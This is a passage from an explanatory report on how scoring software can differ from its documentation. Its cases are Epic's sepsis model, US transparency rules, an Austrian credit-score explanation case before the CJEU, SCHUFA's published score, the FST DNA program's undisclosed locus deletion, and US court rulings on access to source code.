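| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were the same, so the difference of 0.09 comes entirely from how sepsis was defined. A vendor could use any of the three definitions and truthfully report the result as the accuracy for "sepsis".

The mix of patients has an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the people in this study went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Patients with minor problems are easy to tell from seriously ill ones, so including them raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The 2021 study covered hospital stays, so comparing its 0.63 directly with 0.89 exaggerates the improvement. The comparison by Wong and colleagues is fairer because both versions scored the same patients.

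Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. This holds when they stopped at orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The new version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one, but perhaps more than their summary suggests.

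False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the software flagged 21% of all patients at Mass General Brigham, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had it. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Neither study tested whether the new version saves lives.

Thresholds in the four-site study ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital can learn little from another's settings. All four sites had trained the model on their own data, so in effect each was running a different model. The results are therefore little guide to how the new version performs without local training. Both research teams advise hospitals to adapt their alerts to local conditions, and Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

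Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. The figures in the old information sheet therefore still matter to many patients.

### The US rule on source attributes

After the Michigan study, the US government began to require more documentation for scores like Epic's. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. In its HTI-1 final rule, ONC (2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions", tools that help staff make clinical decisions.

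The HTI-1 rule covers any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. This definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is broad enough to include a logistic regression. Vendors don't have to offer such tools, but if they supply one as part of certified software, they must give users a set of facts about it called "source attributes".

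The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, lists many of the details that vendors must disclose about a tool. These include who developed and funded it, what it outputs, what it is and is not meant for, what data the developer used to train and test it, and whether it uses demographic or social information. Users must be able to reach a plain-language version of these details from within the software. Vendors had until December 31, 2024 to comply.

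With this information, a hospital could have asked better questions about the first sepsis model. A description of the training data, for example, should alert a careful reader to the billing codes. But the rule leaves users to judge whether a tool is valid and fair for their purpose, and it would not have given a hospital the AUC for its own patients.

There seems to be no published study of how well vendors fill in the source attributes. The closest work, Lu (2022), predates the rule. It compared the documentation for Epic's most commonly used models with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. The guidelines contained 220 different items in total, so whether a document counts as complete depends heavily on which guideline the reader applies. A study of the current duty would also have to check whether the entries are specific enough to use. For example, a vendor could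 enter "sepsis" as the predicted outcome but leave out the definition and time window that caused the dispute over Epic's figure.

ONC now wants to remove the duty, which it calls the "model card" requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the 60 criteria in its health IT certification program and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The rule would keep the criterion for decision support but remove the source attributes for predictive tools. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons are that nobody has shown model cards to be clinically useful and that the White House wants less regulation of AI.

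The cards have no demonstrated benefit, but that is weak evidence that they are useless. Vendors had been under the duty for only about a year when the proposal came out, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether hospitals choose or configure tools differently because of it.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still presents HTI-5 as a proposed rule, and there was no clear public sign of a final version by early December 2026, so the duty to supply source attributes is probably still in force. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, Drummond Group, which certifies health software, advises developers to keep their existing disclosures up while the rule is pending.

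## An Austrian credit score and its contradictory explanation

A hospital that doubts Epic's accuracy figures can test the software on its own patients, but a person who doubts their credit score usually has only their own result and whatever explanation the company offers. One woman in Austria received an explanation that contradicted the decision it was meant to explain.

Her case, C-203/22, went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which calls her CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment was by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode.

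### A good score and a refusal

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her only a score, which showed very good credit standing, and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

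In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at its prediction, and that the company had to give her meaningful information or properly justify why it couldn't. The company gave her nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which had to decide exactly what information the company had to give her.

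That court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), pointed out the contradiction when it referred the case to the CJEU. The company had told CK that her credit was particularly good, yet the operator had concluded from the company's actual rating that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court wrote that the company's information was therefore "with high probability" untrue. In the CJEU's summary, the Vienna court saw "clear indications" that the information was "contrary to the facts".

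The refusal is good evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't show the cause. Neither court reports the rating the operator received. The company may have described a formula it did not use, which would be a formula gap. It may have calculated two scores, one for the operator and another to answer CK's request. Or the operator may have misread the rating or set an unusually strict cut-point, although that is hard to reconcile with a very good score.

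The CJEU did not choose between these possibilities. It discussed the "actual" assessment only on the assumption that the Vienna court could establish what it was. If the company had never shown CK the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it as part of her personal data. If that profile differed from the result of equal weighting, the company had to explain the difference.

### The right to an explanation

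The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people find out what data an organization holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 prohibits most decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

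In CK's case, the operator made the decision and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score. This could have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because an operator may not know the formula and a credit bureau can say that it didn't make the decision.

The CJEU put CK's case on hold until it had dealt with this problem in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which it decided in December 2023. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the Advocate General's opinion in CK's case, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. An Advocate General is a member of the CJEU who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule.

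Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle when a score stops being decisive, or how anyone could prove that it has. A credit bureau could still argue that no automated decision took place because the lender also looked at other information, and that the bureau therefore owes no explanation.

Scholars had also disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in Article 22's list of safeguards. In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people this right, so a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

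The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell from it which of their data the software used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company also can't refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a bureau might say that someone would have passed if they had lived at their address for two more years.

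The important words for documentation gaps are "actually applied". An explanation of a formula that the company did not use fails this test, however clear it is. The Vienna court had made the same point more bluntly, writing that an invented, false answer cannot satisfy a right to information.

### Why accuracy matters to the person scored

A hypothetical example shows how a wrong explanation of a credit score can stop someone from contesting a decision. A company gives each customer up to 100 points apiece for age, household and address, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Lenders reject anyone whose total is below 50. One woman has 90 points for age, 60 for her household and 30 for her address.

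The company tells her that the three count equally, which gives her a total of 60. On that account she passed, so there is nothing for her to dispute. In fact, the program gives age a weight of 0.1, household 0.2 and address 0.7:

(0.1 × 90) + (0.2 × 60) + (0.7 × 30) = 9 + 12 + 21 = 42

She was refused because of her address. If the company's file contains an old address and the current one is worth 60 points, correcting it would raise her total to 63 and reverse the decision. Given a true explanation, she would have known to check her address and found the mistake.

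A company's explanation can therefore leave a person worse informed than if the company had said nothing. Without one, the woman would have known that she didn't know the reason, and might have checked all the data in her file.

### Checking the explanation

CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. Most wrong explanations would be harder to spot. Suppose the company in the example replaces its explanation and tells the woman that age doesn't count, household has a weight of 0.4 and address has a weight of 0.6. She does the sum and gets 42, which matches her score even though the explanation is still false.

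| Formula | Her score | Score of a second customer (50, 50 and 80 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 |
| Weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 | 42 | 68 |
| Weights the program uses (0.1, 0.2 and 0.7) | 42 | 71 |

Many different formulas can produce the same score for one person. She would need other people's scores to tell the formulas apart, and she has no access to those.

Telling her how different data would have changed the result helps only a little. She would have passed with 42 points for her address under the program's formula and with 44 under the false one, and the two statements would sound almost the same to her. She could test either one only if the company changed her data and scored her again, which is possible with an outdated address but not with her age.

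The expert appointed by the Vienna court, a university professor, proposed a much more thorough check. The company would have to give CK the formula, the data it had used, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and the cutoffs at which that value would have changed. Entering her values into the formula would have to produce her actual score.

To show that this was the real formula, the company would also have to list the scores it produced with the same method in the six months before and after CK's, at least 100 in all. It would document all of them in the same way, or at least 25 picked by the court. For each, it would name the client who ordered the score and say when and to whom it sent the result, so the court could confirm the cases were genuine. The company would have to justify any score that didn't fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the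 systems that calculated the scores.

This is a conformance test, with inspection of the software as a fallback, and it would probably have exposed a false formula. It also requires the company to reveal other people's credit scores. Anonymous cases would not be enough, because nobody could confirm that they were real.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether information is meaningful only if the person can use it to establish that it is true. Richard de la Tour largely agreed that it is. He thought the information had to be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he also thought companies did not have to disclose their algorithms, which most people could not understand. It is hard to see how CK could have verified the link without something very close to the formula.

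The CJEU answered this question together with two others and left out the Advocate General's requirement. The court said that people can check whether their personal data are correct, under a different part of Article 15, but not that they must be able to check the explanation. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but no clear right to the evidence that would show whether she has received one.

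Regulators and courts are better placed to check. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien reported that companies routinely cited trade secrets to give little or no answer to requests like CK's. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance for every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also lets regulators demand any information they need for their work.

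This arrangement could allow the expert's test to go ahead without revealing other customers' data to CK. But the weighing is meant to decide how much a person may see, and the CJEU did not take up the Vienna court's suggestion that the authority should also verify whether the explanation is true. The judgment leaves such a check possible but not guaranteed. The Vienna court also worried that if only a judge sees the details, the person still can't argue against them.

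Much would also depend on how thoroughly the authority investigates. In CK's case, a court ruled that the company's answer was insufficient, but the City of Vienna later accepted it as sufficient.

### Back in the national courts

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK. By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that it had done so. If it hasn't, CK has waited more than seven years since the federal court ruled in her favor. The same federal court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, also suspended at least one other case until the CJEU had ruled on hers.

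Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for financial service providers in a notice that a general description of how credit scoring works would probably no longer be enough. An explanation must deal with the individual's own case. Companies that claim trade secrets may have to hand them over to the regulator, and those that fail to explain or to cooperate could be fined.

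The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) later found that another credit bureau, KSV1870, had breached both Article 22 and Article 15(1)(h) over an automated score, in a case brought by the privacy organization noyb. The complaint also named an energy supplier, so the case had the same three-sided structure as CK's. Rulings like this give companies a reason to provide better explanations, though a regulator can find an explanation inadequate without testing whether it is true.

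A German court has been more specific about what an explanation must contain. According to the headnotes to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a credit bureau must explain which data affected the result, how, and with what weight. The "equal weighting" in CK's case would have answered the last point if it had been true. The headnotes also describe a score as a factual claim, not an opinion, which helps people who want to challenge a score because a factual claim can be wrong.

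### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA has gone further than the CJEU requires. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, and in March 2026 it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria.

SCHUFA says it wanted to reflect changes in consumer behavior since its previous scores came out in 2016, such as the growth of very small loans, and to meet public demand for control over personal data. The law professor Blasek (2025), in *Zur Transparenzinitiative der Schufa*, also lists the CJEU's rulings and a planned German law on scoring among the reasons. The legal pressure probably helped but can't explain everything, because no ruling required the company to publish its points.

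A score made of simple sums avoids much of the difficulty in CK's case. People can add up their own points and compare results, which makes a false description hard to maintain. SCHUFA also says that individuals and companies now see the same score. Previously, people who checked their rating saw a "base score", while companies used one of six scores for different industries. Under such a system, a person could be truthfully told they had a good score and still be refused because of another one, which may be what happened to CK.

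Complaints have continued under the new score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), analyzes cases that local advice centers recorded between March and May 2026. The centers picked out striking examples, so the cases don't show how common the problems are. Several people said that their rating had dropped when SCHUFA switched systems, although their finances had not changed, and that the company answered their questions only in general terms.

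Publishing the new points can't fully answer that complaint. To explain why a rating changed, SCHUFA would also have to explain the old score, whose formula it kept secret.

In another case, someone disputed SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address, the sort of error that an accurate explanation should help people find. The company would correct it only if the person paid for an official certificate and provided it as proof. It did not tell them where the wrong information had come from.

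Other complaints are about the design of the score. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts got 695 points. A score based on such things as the age of a person's credit card can leave out his savings entirely, even if it is calculated correctly. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for a short credit and address history. According to Biallo (2026), a consumer guide, SCHUFA says that age is not one of the criteria. That can be literally true even though young people have had less time to earn points. SCHUFA has disclosed its criteria, so these complaints are not about a gap in the documentation.

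Adding up the points also can't show whether the score predicts missed payments, because that would take data on who later failed to pay. A new section of Germany's data protection law, § 37a, was due to take effect in November 2026 with rules on transparency and on which data companies may use for scoring. vzbv still asks how anyone will ensure that the data and models are valid, and whether the new rules will cover every outside credit score.

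Many companies still use the old scores. About 25% of SCHUFA's industry-score customers had switched, including eight of the 100 largest, according to its undated page *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, but only 25 of the largest 100, to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch. A person rejected by a company that still uses an old score can reproduce their new score exactly without learning anything about the score that led to the refusal.

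## Court access to secret code

In the EU, a judge or regulator can examine a credit bureau's trade secrets and decide how much to show the person being scored. In some American criminal cases, courts have gone further and let the defendant's expert read the software's source code. In one such case, the expert reviewing New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) found a step that its developer had not disclosed.

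A public laboratory built FST, which weighs evidence about a past crime instead of forecasting risk. It is included here for comparison because a court-ordered review found behavior that the laboratory's published validation did not describe.

### How FST weighs a DNA mixture

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people who handled it, often very little from each. Some of the DNA may go undetected, and stray fragments may contaminate the sample. FST helps analysts decide whether a suspect's DNA is in such a mixture by calculating a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of seeing the same data if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not.

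The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the program did this with DNA frequencies for four population groups, and that the laboratory reported only the lowest of the four results, to be cautious. A ratio between 1 and 10 was described as "limited" support for the claim that the suspect had contributed DNA, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

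Because the ratios multiply, a single locus can change the result a great deal. Suppose a program uses just three loci, with ratios of 30, 10 and 0.02:

30 × 10 × 0.02 = 6

The report would call this limited support. Without the third locus, the ratio would be 300, and the report would call it strong.

### The undisclosed step

New York State's Commission on Forensic Science approved FST based on a validation study by the laboratory, which had tested the program on 439 mixtures with known contributors. The laboratory began using FST on real cases in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately for maintenance. When FST came back online in June, it had a new function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which the laboratory did not disclose to the commission.

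The function adds up the frequencies of the DNA variants found at a locus in each of the four population groups. If the total reaches 97% in any group, the program deletes that locus from the calculation. The total should never exceed 100%, but it sometimes did, perhaps because of contamination or because the program gave rare variants a minimum frequency. The laboratory dealt with this by removing every locus whose total came close to 100%. It did not note these removals in its case reports.

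For more than five years, the laboratory refused to let defense experts review FST, even under a protective order, a court order under which named people may examine confidential material but can be punished for passing it on. In 2016, the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the laboratory to give the defense the source code under such an order. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working as a defense expert, carried out what *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* calls the first review of FST's code. The defense experts found the function. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017, apparently always with the function in place.

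This was a formula gap, since the programmers added the step on purpose and the description left it out. Matthews and colleagues write that the step contradicted the method the laboratory had described in sworn testimony and peer-reviewed articles.

Eugene Lien, an assistant director of the laboratory, said in a June 2017 affidavit that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to be submitted to the commission. Few people could test this claim until ProPublica and a Yale Law School clinic asked the judge to unseal the material. The judge released the experts' findings and the full source code, and ProPublica published the code.

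### The measured effect

Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, ran two copies of the published program, one with the function and one without it, on the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures. The copy without it stands in for the original 2011 version, whose code has never been public. The function deleted at least one locus in 104 mixtures, or 23.7%. A step that discards data from that many samples is part of the method, so Lien's description was wrong on the point that mattered to the commission.

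The effect on the results was much smaller. The researchers compared all the mixtures with their true contributors, and then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them. These counts come from their tables and use the lowest of the four ratios, as the laboratory's reports did:

| Wrong results | Without the function | With the function |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio points away from a true contributor (1,245 comparisons) | 255 | 257 |
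| Ratio points toward a non-contributor (28,000 comparisons) | 23 | 23 |

The paper concludes from a plot of all four ratios that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion" for people whose DNA was absent. The results a court would have seen don't show this skew. The function made five ratios wrongly favor inclusion of non-contributors, but it also corrected five that had done so without it. Among non-contributors, 43 verbal labels moved toward inclusion and 73 moved away from it. The paper also notes that its false inclusion rate of 0.08% is higher than the 0.03% in the laboratory's full study. The rate was also 0.08% without the function, so the difference probably comes from the choice of mixtures.

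The function deletes loci based only on the evidence sample, not the suspect's DNA, which may explain why its effect had no clear direction. A locus where the mixture contains nearly all the common variants is usually weak evidence, since almost anyone would fit. It matters most to someone with an uncommon variant that the mixture lacks. If the variants in the mixture account for 97% of those in the population, only about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²) have such a variant. Deleting the locus could remove the best evidence of innocence for one of them, but for most other people it removes slight evidence against them.

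Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. They blame sloppy repairs and a system that gave nobody a reason to disclose the repairs. Two of the group were defense lawyers, and Adams had worked for the defense, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat the test. The review proved that the documentation was wrong, but not that the software was biased against defendants. Whether or not it was biased, a person whose result had changed could not have known about the change.

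### Loomis and the right to check the inputs

Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited his high COMPAS score, never got a review like this. In a brief to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, his lawyer argued that COMPAS's secrecy prevented defendants from challenging its scientific validity, and objected to the software's use of gender (Rosenberg, 2016). The court rejected both arguments in July 2016. No justice dissented, though two wrote separate opinions.

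The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind his score, and it also relied on the score's limited role. The sentencing judge had said that other, independent factors supported the decision, so COMPAS had not determined it. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* quotes the holding that considering a score at sentencing does not violate due process "if used properly, observing the limitations and cautions set forth herein". According to *Sentence by Numbers* (2018), permitted uses include deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

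A defendant who checks the inputs can correct a wrong answer but can't tell whether the program calculates the score correctly. A Dutch suspect could have confirmed all 13 of his OxRec answers and still received a percentage from the formula meant for former prisoners. In COMPAS, the software appears to depart from the printed equation in how it handles age, the easiest input to verify.

Loomis may also have been unable to check all the inputs. His report listed fewer questions than Northpointe's 2012 guide gives for either of the two main scores.

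In a commentary quoted by Rudin and colleagues, the law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out a weakness in the argument that the score was only advisory: if the calculation is a trade secret, the judge understands it no better than the defense does. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a new drug treatment program. A judge who doesn't know how many points the score gives for age or criminal history has no way to weigh the treatment against the score. The judge can either ignore the score or more or less follow it, and if the judge follows it, it is no longer just advisory.

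Judges routinely weigh opinions that include no numbers, such as a probation officer's view of whether someone will cooperate. A lawyer can ask the officer for reasons, but nobody in the courtroom could explain how the risk-assessment software COMPAS had reached its result.

The written warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required do little to help. The one on secrecy states that the product's proprietary nature has been "invoked to prevent disclosure" of how the score weighs its factors. That would be true whether or not the program worked correctly, so the warning gives a judge a reason for caution without indicating whether a particular score is too high or too low. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the ruling cited the newsroom's own investigation of COMPAS, so the judges were aware of some outside research.

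In the court's defense, nobody had shown it a fault in the software. Rudin and colleagues published their evidence about age years later, and it concerned scores from Florida. If the other factors really were enough to justify the sentence, a corrected score would have made no difference to Loomis. But a defendant without access to the code has almost no way to produce the evidence of a fault that would justify granting access.

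### Pickett and access to the code

Corey Pickett, a defendant in Hudson County, New Jersey, faced DNA evidence from TrueAllele, a commercial program that does the same kind of work as FST. Its developer, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret. Before a jury could hear the evidence, the judge had to hold a Frye hearing on whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Pickett wanted his expert to examine and test the code before that hearing.

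Cybergenetics offered a limited inspection. According to Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), whose lawyers represented an organization supporting Pickett, the reviewer could have taken only handwritten notes and could not have run the program. The defense asked for fuller access under a protective order. The trial judge refused, and Pickett appealed before his trial began.

Matthews (2022) explains that a reviewer needs searchable files to jump from the place where a program calls a function to the function itself. A reviewer also needs a debugger, a standard tool that runs a program one step at a time, to see which parts of the code process the data in a given case. Someone reading a printout of FST's code might have noticed that the program could delete a locus, but they would have had to run it on a particular defendant's data to learn whether it had done so in that case.

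In February 2021, an appeals court ruled for Pickett. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) held that when prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need for the code can have it under a protective order. The trial judge should consider:

- whether the request has a rational basis, including how far expert testimony supports it
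- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case.

Access also extends to development records such as bug reports and change logs, which can be as useful as the code. A complete log for FST would have shown the June 2011 change.

According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021), Judge Fasciale found that full access to the code bore directly on whether the method was generally accepted. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the judge as calling independent code review "critical" in some cases where civil liberties are at stake.

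Courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code. Many of them relied on *Foley*, a Pennsylvania case in which the court said that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey court found this reasoning unsound and said that later courts had built a "house of cards" by repeating it without scrutiny.

Pickett also had a practical advantage over Loomis. Prosecutors needed a judge's permission to use the DNA result, so the court could keep it from the jury until the defense had seen the code. A sentencing judge can normally read a risk score without a hearing on its admissibility. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred COMPAS scores until Northpointe disclosed the weights, but it would have had to create that rule itself.

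### Later reviews and disputed examples

The ruling in *Pickett* settled who could examine TrueAllele's code, and it is not evidence that TrueAllele has a fault. The appeals court relied on faults in other programs. Prosecutors objected to this in asking the state's highest court to overturn the decision, and argued that the appeals court had in effect required them to prove TrueAllele infallible. An error in one company's software doesn't prove an error in another's, but it does show that validated programs of this type can contain faults, which is a reason to examine TrueAllele's code.

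People disagree about how often code review finds such faults. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), experts hired by the defense in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case that also involved TrueAllele, said that flaws had turned up in FST, in a rival program called STRmix, and in breathalyzers. They wrote that these flaws "frequently went undiscovered until the source code was reviewed" in court and had called thousands of convictions into question. Adams and Matthews (2021) gave further evidence in the same case in *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*.

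Thirteen days after the *Pickett* decision, STRmix (2021) published a statement saying that some claims about its software in the supporting briefs were incorrect. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since one sells the software and the other testifies against it. Of these examples, FST deserves the most weight, because outsiders can inspect both its code and its test results.

### The case for keeping code closed

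Vendors and prosecutors argue that validation studies are enough to judge a program's reliability without its source code. In these studies, a laboratory runs the program on samples with known answers and counts the mistakes, and scientists publish the results in peer-reviewed journals. They also argue that the code took years to write and that a competitor who obtained it could copy the product cheaply. In Pickett's case, prosecutors said they had already given the defense a great deal of information about TrueAllele's reliability.

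Part of this argument is strong. A court wants to know how often a program is wrong, and a validation study measures that directly. Code review can uncover faults that hardly affect the results. For example, the hidden step found in the FST review barely changed the total number of wrong results.

A validation study is evidence only about the version of the software it tested. The laboratory changed FST after validating it, and courts continued to hear about the original study. Someone outside the laboratory could have discovered the change from the change log or the code, but not from the study.

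Validation can also miss rare faults. Suppose an unusual combination of data triggers a fault in a program, causing a mistake in one of every 1,000 cases. The chance that a study of 439 samples includes no such case is 0.999⁴³⁹, or about 64%.

Even a fault that occurs during the study may go unnoticed. Matthews and colleagues point out that no true likelihood ratio exists for a DNA mixture, so nobody can compare the program's number with the right answer. A study can check only whether the ratio is above 1 for people who contributed to the mixture and below 1 for people who didn't. In the three-locus example above, the result would still count as a success if a fault changed a true contributor's ratio from 6 to 300. Risk scores have the same problem, because nobody knows a person's true chance of being arrested again. OxRec's developers could test its average accuracy on thousands of past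 cases, but no outcome could show that one man's 46% should have been 52%.

It also matters who runs the studies, because a developer tends to design a study to show that the product works, while a defense expert looks for the conditions under which it fails. According to Matthews and colleagues, developers usually conduct the published validations of DNA software, and laboratories seldom publish their own.

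### Trade secrets and protective orders

*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), by the law professor Rebecca Wexler, is the most influential attack on the trade-secret argument. It opposes giving companies a privilege, or legal right to withhold evidence, for trade secrets in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking valuable information, and a defendant who wants to challenge the evidence is not a rival. Where disclosure carries a commercial risk, a judge can limit it with a protective order. Matthews and colleagues add that a company whose results courts already accept has a large head start over competitors, so further secrecy may mainly shield the product from criticism.

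Protective orders can carry serious penalties. The court in *Pickett* said that such an order must have "teeth" and mentioned contempt of court, professional discipline and the loss of a license. No penalty can make leaked code secret again, as a vendor may object, but companies take the same risk with their own programmers. The objection is more convincing when the proposed expert works for a competitor, but a judge can then require a different expert.

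The Champion (2018), a magazine for criminal defense lawyers, reported that courts had often denied expert review of secret code, even under a protective order. It attributed these refusals to a poor understanding of why independent analysis matters.

A protective order can also harm people outside the case. The experts in *Johnson* could not publish their findings about FST until the judge lifted the order. In the meantime, other defendants whose cases depended on the program could not learn about the deleted data. Confidentiality makes a review acceptable to the vendor, but it can keep the findings from the people who need them most. A judge could keep the code confidential but let the experts report any disagreement between the program and its published description. Most such findings, including the one about FST, can be stated in a sentence or two without revealing anything a competitor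 could use.

Defendants who cannot afford a lawyer also rarely have the resources to test software, so a right to see the code may help only those with a well-funded public defender or a willing academic. Vendors could fairly object to repeating the same expensive review in hundreds of cases. That is a reason to do one thorough review and share the results, which is impossible when the findings are sealed.

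### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony in US federal courts to rest on reliable methods. It applies to an expert who uses software, but it does not clearly apply if a party presents the software's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such "machine-generated" evidence to the same standard.

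The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes the response as mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already admitting AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. A few commenters saw no problem yet, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

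In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal and prepared a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead. The draft's definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people, so it could well cover a formula as simple as COMPAS. A party offering evidence from such a system would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough.

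Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about how and why it works. Secrecy would therefore count against the evidence. But the draft would not give a defendant the source code, and according to the note, validation studies showing a low error rate can sometimes make up for a process that nobody can explain.

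The rule would not have exposed the problem with FST. It applies only when no expert testifies, and laboratories normally send an analyst to testify about DNA results. Rule 702 would govern that testimony, as it does now.

No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence (FRE) 707 is in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee's parent body took no action in June. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on faked recordings. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. By early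 December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the committee had agreed to publish the new draft for comment.

As an alternative, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin suggests treating an AI system's output as hearsay, the category that generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them (abstract posted in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which outputs to admit.

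### Sentencing and bail

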